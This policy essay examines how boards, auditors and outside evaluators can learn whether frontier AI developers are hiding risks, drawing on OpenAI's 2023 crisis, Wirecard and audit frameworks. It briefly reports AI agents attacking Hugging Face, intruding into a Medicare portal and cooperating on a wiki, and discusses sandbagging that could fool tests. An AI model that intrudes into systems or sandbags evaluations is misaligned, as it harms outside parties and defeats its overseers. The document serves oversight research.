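Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. They report directly to the board instead of to the managers they examine, which should make them more independent. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, call this arrangement standard practice in listed companies and financial firms. They found mostly tests of particular models and security certificates at AI developers, and little evidence that anyone checks the organisation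 as a whole. Internal auditors also rely on colleagues for files and answers, and a chief executive may influence their budget and careers.

Directors can also talk to staff directly instead of relying on papers from management. But executives often choose who presents at a board meeting, and an employee who criticises them there may be punished for it later. OpenAI's directors relied heavily on such conversations in 2023 and found them hard to act on.

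### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. According to a later company statement reported by BNN Bloomberg (2024), more than 95% of employees asked for him back. He returned within days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats and have since given examples of the difficulties they faced as directors.

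Toner said in May 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. Readers discussing the transcript in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT* replied that staff had regarded it as a "low-key research preview", and that developers had been able to use the underlying model since March. Management may therefore have thought the launch too small to report to the board. But Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

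Toner's more serious complaint was that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. According to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*, she and McCauley testified in the Musk case that Altman had told them a new model had passed its safety review when it had not.

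The journalist Keach Hagey had described what may be the same episode in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. By her account, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. No executive mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, but an employee told one of the directors about it in a corridor afterwards.

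Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Sam Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…*, reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) adds that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and that his account did not match Altman's. If she hadn't checked, she could have passed the claim on to the directors in good faith.

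Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that he put it into a 52-page document for the board. He had acknowledged in an earlier deposition that much of it came from Murati rather than his own observation. After Altman's dismissal, Sutskever feared that the company would collapse and voted to reinstate him.

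The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion and had described their reasons accurately in public, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had moved too fast for a full inquiry and had given Altman no opportunity to respond. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the report itself.

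Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reported that Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, answered Toner's podcast interview by citing WilmerHale's review, which had concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. That conclusion is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the directors had discovered a dangerous model, but it doesn't refute Toner, because directors may have no particular worry about a product and still be unable to trust what they hear about its safety. OpenAI's summary does not address whether Altman's statements about the safety reviews were true, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

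Altman rejected the accusations in court in May 2026, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer put the former directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them (Gold and Delouya, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit that month (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but Musk had sued over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his board.

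Murati's testimony is probably the strongest evidence against Altman. She compared his statement with its supposed source, and she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. But she now runs a competing company, and Altman may have misunderstood his lawyers. If he told the directors that a model had passed a review when he knew it hadn't, he concealed the truth by making a false statement. No court or published review has found that he did this.

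The directors also struggled to use what staff had told them. Senior leaders had confided grave concerns about Altman, which some later played down, Toner says in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Murati herself pressed the board to justify the dismissal more fully, which it probably couldn't have done without exposing the people who had confided in it.

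### Zatko's allegations about Twitter

In November 2020 Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, to run its security after intruders took over several celebrities' accounts. The chief executive, Parag Agrawal, fired him in January 2022. That July, Zatko filed complaints with three federal agencies, and newspapers and broadcasters published them in August.

Zatko alleged that executives had deliberately misled the board about security. He said they told him to report his first findings aloud instead of in writing and to present selected data that created a false impression of progress. He also said they had an outside consultant's report edited to hide the extent of the problems. In one example, executives told directors that 92% of employees' computers had security software installed, but did not mention that the software had rated about a third of those computers insecure. On those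 figures, only about 61% of the company's computers had the software and were rated secure.

Twitter replied that it had dismissed Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance" and that he was spreading a false narrative. His dismissal gave him a motive to blame the company, but he repeated his main claims under oath to a Senate committee.

Twitter had been under a federal order on data security since 2011, and in May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million over a different breach of that order, its use of customers' phone numbers for advertising. No regulator or court is publicly known to have decided whether executives misled the board. Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dissolved the board, removing the people who had the most reason to find out.

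If Zatko described the 92% figure correctly, it was selective disclosure of a kind directors can catch. They needed no technical training to ask what the software had found on the computers where Twitter had installed it.

### The warnings about OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's reforms after the 2023 crisis included an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. In 2026, two employees with a safety concern wrote to the executives instead of using the hotline.

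The two emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time, and they added no new security measures. The *New York Times* reported this in September 2026, in an article that DT Next republished. The *Times*'s reporters had seen messages, but the newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

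OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development to strengthen security. These statements do not explain the executives' reply to the two employees.

The *Times* did not report whether anyone told the board about the warnings, and it did not name the executives who received them. Altman sits on the board, so one director may have known, but employees told the newspaper that he was not closely involved in security.

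On the published facts, this was a poor decision by executives rather than concealment from the board, because nobody has shown that directors asked about test monitoring or that anyone decided to keep the emails from them. It is also uncertain whether the employees could have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's staff missed the significance of other early signs. But a board that had read the emails could have asked why the release date mattered more than the monitoring. Even the quarterly summaries under the Illinois law would have left out the emails, because the employees did not send them through an anonymous channel.

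### What the law expects directors to know

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where courts have been ruling for thirty years on when directors are liable for problems they failed to notice.

The doctrine takes its name from Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors for referring patients. In 1996 a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them important information. The state's supreme court later confirmed that directors can break this duty either by failing to set up any reporting system at all or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring its reports.

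For years almost nobody won such a case. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for listeria over several years, but the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject and didn't require management to report on it. Blue Bell followed the ordinary food regulations, but the court held that this wasn't enough, because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only food, and the directors had apparently made no effort to oversee it.

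Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue the company's directors on two grounds. The first was that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, no regular safety reports and no established route for employees' complaints to reach it. The second was the directors' response to the first crash, which the judge treated as a red flag. The directors heard about the crash, but she found it reasonable to infer that they treated it as a publicity problem and ignored what it suggested about the aircraft.

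Both rulings came before any trial, so they established only that the shareholders' claims were strong enough to proceed. Blue Bell's case then settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million.

A red flag must reach the directors and point fairly clearly to unlawful conduct or grave danger. A regulator's warning letter or a fatal accident would usually count. The two emails at OpenAI would not count against directors who never saw them, but the emails could still be evidence that the company had no working system for reporting problems to the board.

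In a 2023 case about McDonald's, another Delaware judge held that officers also have a duty to report red flags in their own area upwards. An AI developer's head of security could be personally liable for keeping a grave warning from the board in bad faith. The *Times* account does not show that anyone at OpenAI did so.

Most of these lawsuits still fail, largely because shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. Because they sue on the company's behalf, they must also usually give specific reasons why the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue before they can use the lawsuit to obtain evidence. They can ask to inspect the company's records first, but in 2025 Delaware narrowed this right mainly to formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, so shareholders who suspect that management misled the board will mostly see what management gave the board.

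The case against SolarWinds' directors shows how little a board may need to hear about a risk for its directors to avoid liability. Hackers had used the company's software to enter government networks. Shareholders complained that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack was discovered. A judge dismissed the case in 2022 because the directors had assigned the subject to a committee, the committee had received a briefing, and nothing suggested bad faith.

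Safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to the ice cream maker Blue Bell, and shareholders can now cite a specific law, California's SB 53. A developer whose board never discussed dangerous capabilities would be in real legal danger. But a board that received regular but misleading slides would probably be safe, because Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. That is fair to the directors, but it means the duty of oversight does little to expose a deceptive executive.

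The doctrine may even discourage directors from learning too much. A long list of incidents in the board's papers helps directors oversee the company, but a shareholder could later accuse them of ignoring the red flags it contains. Company lawyers may therefore prefer that the board see only the single slide.

### Ways around the executives

An internal audit team is much harder to obstruct if the board appoints its head, sets that person's pay and approves the team's audit plan. At the telephone company WorldCom in 2002, Cynthia Cooper's internal auditors found billions of dollars of ordinary costs that accountants had recorded as investments. The finance chief asked her to postpone the work. She went to the head of the board's audit committee, and within weeks the company admitted misstating $3.8 billion.

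Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits of an AI developer into three levels. Auditors could check the model itself, for instance whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behavior. They could check the systems around it, such as logging and access to unreleased models. Or they could check governance, including whether serious warnings reach the people who should receive them.

Checking the model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists and the results soon go out of date. Governance is cheaper to audit and changes slowly. It is probably the best place for a board worried about concealment to start, because an auditor who traces twenty old tickets from the first alert towards the board can see where each one stopped. She would need the tickets and the staff's messages, because from the company's policies and organisation charts alone she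 could confirm only that a route to the board exists on paper.

Gomez and colleagues propose a design but have not tested it. They cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases. Deeper access also increases the number of people who could leak or lose valuable secrets. The EU's Code of Practice already asks its signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of checking and to report the results to the board, but lets each company decide who does the checking.

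Private sessions, in which directors meet the auditors or safety staff without executives present, require almost no resources. American stock exchanges already require listed companies' independent directors to meet without management. OpenAI's history suggests that directors should schedule these sessions regularly, so that nobody has to approach a director informally to raise a concern. It also suggests that they should treat what they hear as the start of an inquiry, in which they ask for documents and let the accused executive respond. WilmerHale criticised OpenAI's 2023 board for not conducting such an inquiry.

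Directors can also ask for the full incident list instead of a summary. At Larkfield, the list could give each of the 300 tickets one line with its number, date, label and the name of whoever chose the label. The directors could then have an independent engineer reread 30 tickets chosen at random. If managers had mislabelled 15 of the 300, she would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one. If they had mislabelled only the ticket about the agent, her chance would be 10%. Random checks can reveal a habit of playing down incidents but will probably miss a single deliberate mislabelling, so she should also reread every ticket that involves deleted logs or access to somebody else's system.

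Such checks need someone who understands the material and doesn't work for the people who wrote it. A board can hire its own technical advisers, as long as it pays them from its own budget and management gives them access to the company's systems. But Hagey describes a check on GPT-4 that needed no expertise, in which Toner asked to see three approvals and received one.

### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

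OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of the committee's leaders. The company had dismantled an earlier safety team weeks before, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). A committee that included Altman could hardly act as a check on him, and he left it that September. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set out the committee's present role in October 2025, when they allowed OpenAI to reorganise as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit foundation.

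Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose directors.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A committee of the foundation's board | Outside the company, with power over its board |
| Strongest power | Can require safety measures and halt a model's release | Can choose and remove a majority of the directors |
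| Information it is promised | Briefings on tests before major releases and reports on monitoring afterwards; its chair can attend the for-profit company's board meetings and see its safety papers | Notice of certain actions that would significantly change the company |
| Main weakness | Company leaders give the briefings | It has no public power to stop a release, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change its terms |

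OpenAI's committee is better placed to catch a concealed risk, because it can act on a single model and has a stated right to regular information. Anthropic's trustees can do more in the long run, since directors who tolerate deception could lose their seats, but the trustees would first have to learn of it. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised to give the trustees the report on a model's dangerous capabilities before going ahead with the model. The company rewrote that policy in February 2026, and a policy is easier to change than a legal right. Neither company has published a rule that entitles its overseers to see every incident ticket or to speak to any employee alone.

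Some OpenAI staff do talk to the company's directors. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had discussed his work with board members. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

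The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes a board safety committee, so more boards may soon have one. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well these committees work. In 2025, the Associated Press asked Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's committee, whether it had ever halted or changed a release. He declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

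## How deep an audit must go to detect deception

OpenAI's safety committee learns about the company's models from briefings by company leaders. An outside auditor could compare those briefings with the company's records, but she would also depend on the company to show her the right records. Whether she catches a lie depends on how much she can examine beyond what managers give her.

### Error, fraud and two kinds of assurance

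Financial auditors distinguish fraud from error by intent. Inventing a customer is fraud, whereas accidentally typing a figure into the wrong column is an error. Fraud is harder to find because the person committing it is trying to deceive the auditors. A manager may forge documents, get colleagues to support his story or keep a transaction out of the books.

Suppose Larkfield has 40 sets of test logs, and one of them contradicts its published safety report. If the contradiction is an honest mistake, an auditor who picks ten sets at random has a 25% chance of finding it. If managers removed that set from the list before she picked, she won't find it however many sets she samples. To learn whether the list is complete, she would need evidence from a source the managers don't control.

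Accountants offer two main levels of confidence. In a review, which gives limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for inconsistent figures. They report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. In a full audit, which gives reasonable assurance, they also inspect documents and ask banks and customers to confirm what the company claims. They state that the accounts give a fair picture.

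Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and auditing standards warn that even a properly conducted audit may miss a skilful fraud. Much of the public believes that a proper audit would catch it, and Brundage and colleagues call this mismatch an "expectations gap". The German company Wirecard passed full audits for years while it reported money that probably never existed.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

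Wirecard processed card payments for online shops, and in 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. It said much of its profit came from partner firms in Asia and the Middle East, which handled payments where Wirecard had no licence. The proceeds were supposedly in bank accounts that a trustee in Singapore managed for Wirecard.

The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. An auditor should confirm a bank balance by writing to the bank and receiving the answer directly, so that the client cannot alter it. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that EY had failed to do this from 2016 to 2018 for the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. Singapore prosecutors later charged the trustee, who may have looked like an independent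 witness, with falsifying letters about the balances.

The *Financial Times* published detailed allegations about Wirecard's accounts in 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning bets against the company's shares and filing a criminal complaint against the journalists. That October, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business had existed as described. Wirecard had delivered documents late, and the partners had not cooperated.

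By then Wirecard was saying the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June both banks said the documents describing the accounts were false. Wirecard announced that EY could find no evidence for €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, and filed for insolvency a week later.

EY called the Wirecard case an elaborate fraud involving people in several countries, and said that even a very thorough audit might not uncover such collusion. That is true of some frauds, but this one collapsed within days once the banks answered directly. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from new audits of listed companies for two years. Markus Braun, Wirecard's chief executive, denied wrongdoing at his trial and blamed others.

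EY had promised reasonable assurance every year, but this more demanding type of audit did not help once the auditors let the evidence pass through the company. An AI auditor is in much the same position when she asks a developer to list its models or tests a copy that the developer chose for her. The closest equivalent to writing to the bank may be asking a cloud supplier how much computing power the developer used.

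### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues adapted the accountants' idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can give.

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
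| Access | Questions and answers, with safeguards on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Part of the model's internal workings; sample logs; incident and decision records; staff interviews | Every model in full; training data; any system, decision or relevant employee | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings |
| Methods | The auditor's own tests; limited attempts to defeat safeguards; review of documents | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; looking for sandbagging; checking that the tested model is the one in use | Automatic monitoring of models and computing power; review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
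| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot rule out | Any intentional concealment | Undeclared models; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Collusion among several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Completely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
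| Readiness, as of January 2026 | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At the second, they gather their own evidence but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues therefore think both levels can find errors but are less likely to find fraud. A second-level auditor might discover that Larkfield had published only its most flattering test runs, but she probably wouldn't discover a model it had never declared.

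They recommend the first level as a minimum for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They don't expect audits at either level to catch a determined liar. The recommendation is still defensible, because in January they considered the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, and carelessness may well be more common than fraud. But a board or regulator that receives a clean second-level report should not treat it as evidence that nobody lied.

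Since January, governments appear to have done more to demand audits than engineers have to make the deepest ones possible. Illinois has passed its audit law, and six companies have promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But no developer or auditor appears to have published an audit at the third level or above.

The third level also looks harder now that OpenAI has had to review billions of old agent runs to find the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. An auditor with complete access to the company in July would have faced the same unread logs, and she would have found the intrusion only if she also had the tools and staff to search on that scale.

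### Sound audits of the wrong thing

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four kinds.

The first is portfolio blindness, in which the auditor examines the most visible model and overlooks the others. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so an audit of ChatGPT would not have covered it. The company may also have preview versions for business partners, or models with fewer safeguards for a government customer.

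Configuration drift happens when somebody changes the system around the model after the audit. For example, somebody changed Grok's hidden instructions in May 2025, and an audit finished the day before would not have covered the new version. Giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter can also make an audit out of date.

Answers or agents that seem safe individually can also be dangerous in combination. A model may refuse to write an attack program but answer five innocent-looking questions in separate chats, and a user can then combine the answers into that program. An evaluator who tested a single OpenAI agent could not have seen how the agents cooperated on the German wiki.

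Finally, a company may protect its product well and its internal systems badly. In 2023 a hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from employees' messages, so the security of ChatGPT itself was irrelevant. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without any of the safeguards that an auditor had tested.

A dishonest company could deliberately lead auditors into all of these errors, which honest companies can cause by accident. It could offer the auditor its best-behaved product, agree on a narrow scope and let readers assume that the conclusions cover everything, even though every sentence in her report might be true. She can make this harder by listing what she did not examine and why. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say she should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

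### How much access an evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) examines what an outsider needs to test one model for dangerous abilities, a narrower question than the assurance levels address. It covers access to the model, information about it and time to do the work.

An evaluator can have one of three types of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator can ask questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including permission to train the model further.

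They then define three access levels and match them to the EU's Code of Practice. The Code tells companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean any of three standards, but doesn't say what those standards require in practice.

| Access level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough | Matching standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
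| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Models with significantly greater abilities | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

This matching is the researchers' interpretation and does not bind the EU's AI Office. If they are right, a developer could sometimes satisfy the Code with black-box access. That would be risky if the model might be sandbagging, because black-box methods misled the testers most in the 2025 auditing game.

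Evaluators also need time to design tests, fix faulty ones and run them again, so those given generous access for three days may learn little more than those given poor access for a month. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. Some other evaluators have had more than 20 working days.

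### Objections to deeper audits

The fee alone is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in Illinois, would spend 0.2% of that revenue on a $1 million audit and 1% on a $5 million one. Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain, but an audit would be affordable even if it cost twice as much.

Delay is a stronger objection. Twenty working days is about a quarter of the 110 days that reportedly pass between one developer's major models. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contract terms and a staff member to deal with evaluators, which would save some time on negotiation and questions. But a company that accepts thorough audits could still fall behind one that refuses them, which is a reason to make audits compulsory for both.

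Developers also worry about leaks. An evaluator can sometimes work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, and one who works for several developers may accidentally carry ideas between them. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. In response, Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators measure a model's internal workings remotely, without giving them the weights. They also suggest temporary accounts, logs of which files evaluators open, and supervised reading rooms. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried sealed computing environments that protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in use.

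Some of these safeguards could help a company that has something to hide. When Senate staff investigating the CIA used computers the agency supplied, the CIA could see what they were reading. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which the developer can't watch or influence the tests. Under the Illinois law, if a developer forbids an auditor to keep copies of documents, the auditor will struggle to prove later that somebody changed one.

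There may also be too few auditors. Many people who understand the most advanced models own shares in the companies that build them, or worked there recently. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from owning shares in the company she audits, but let recent employees advise her on specific technical matters. This is a sensible compromise, although they acknowledge that a lead auditor who doesn't understand the technical work could become a front for an adviser with a financial interest. Accounting firms could also partner with specialist AI testers.

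Another fear is that audits will become a box-ticking exercise. A company that knows the checklist can prepare for it, much as Volkswagen did for the laboratory test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an inquiry when they find something odd. They also want auditors to decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results, so that neither side can adjust the standard afterwards. A public body would inspect the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Congress set up a similar body for financial auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

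The hardest problem is that the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if her fee doesn't depend on the result. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three other economists, tested a change in how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Auditors whom factories had chosen and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less.

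The effect might be smaller for AI, because an auditor's judgement about a company's honesty is harder to check than a smoke measurement. But assigning auditors randomly and paying them from a central fund would be cheap to try, since the companies could still supply the money. Brundage and colleagues already require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor at their third level, so an audit that the developer pays for directly, as Illinois will allow, would fall short of that level however much the auditor saw.

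### Who can order an audit

Illinois's SB 315, whose audits begin in 2028, is still the only state law of its kind. Two California bills introduced in 2025 would have done less. SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits, but certification would have been voluntary. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors, but it would not have required any developer to hire an auditor.

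The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers, and its own staff or the Commission's experts evaluate the models, so developers can't choose a lenient auditor. But these powers are for investigating particular models, and the AI Act does not require a full annual audit of every developer. A company that shows no outward sign of trouble may therefore go a long time without an inspection.

In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. They also agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to give a board committee the reports from both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or specify a single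 testing method.

Under the accord reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an outside assessor will check whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". That could expose broken monitoring, but it doesn't clearly include checking whether the company has told its overseers the truth. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant step that should give people more confidence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A first-level audit would probably satisfy the accord, which sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

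### The draft federal bill

Congress could replace the Illinois audit before it begins. On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have periodically assessed leading developers and their models. Developers could have paid these evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting, including those requiring annual audits in Illinois and incident reports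 in California.

The draft would have required an evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The risk had to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The department could then have asked a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The published accounts of the draft include no similar deadline for an evaluator who discovers that a company has lied about something less dangerous.

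Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker in some ways than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. He praised its provisions for ongoing audits with better access to information, as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation also liked the auditors' access, but objected that developers could write and loosen their own safety standards, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026).

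The podcast host Rob Wiblin argued that the bill would make it extremely hard for anyone to stop a dangerous project, though he understood why Anthropic might not want to give broad powers to an administration it had fought with. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, complained by contrast that the bill would cover too many companies and hurt start-ups.

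Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on 18 October. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his reply. Cimino said the draft put proposals the company had already published into legal language, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. The company had long held that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it set a very strong federal standard. It would now reword the bill to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

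Cimino said that the thresholds for harm came from California law, but that Anthropic would reconsider them. He also pointed out that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and require developers to report a model that broke out of its test environment and entered outside systems. Anthropic was still looking for ways to stop "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the most lenient evaluator. thezvi was unconvinced, partly because the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

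The draft has no legal force, and nobody appears to have introduced it in Congress. In November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, still described it as an early, private draft. Anthropic has not published a final revision.

Congress is more likely to take up the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would have the government license evaluators, but the original text barred states from adding their own audit requirements. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month. Trahan's party will control both chambers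 from January, so she may be able to advance the bill without him. Illinois could then keep any parts of its audit law that are stricter than the federal rules.

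## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see and publish

No American law yet gives outside evaluators a right of access to AI developers, so what they may see and disclose depends on their agreements with the companies. Much of the public evidence about these agreements comes from METR, a nonprofit that has tested models for most of the leading American developers. METR often publishes its terms along with its findings, including terms that weaken those findings.

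### From informal tests to formal reviews

METR began as a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people called these tests audits, but METR said that nobody should consider them audits. Confidentiality agreements covered all the work, METR had no right or duty to report its findings to outsiders, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would influence a release. METR could not train GPT-4 and never received the version that OpenAI released, which handled longer texts and solved some problems better than the versions METR tested.

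Two years later, METR still had limited information about the model it was evaluating, OpenAI's o3. METR acknowledged this in its preliminary evaluation and warned that the set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", as the Future of Life Institute (2026) points out.

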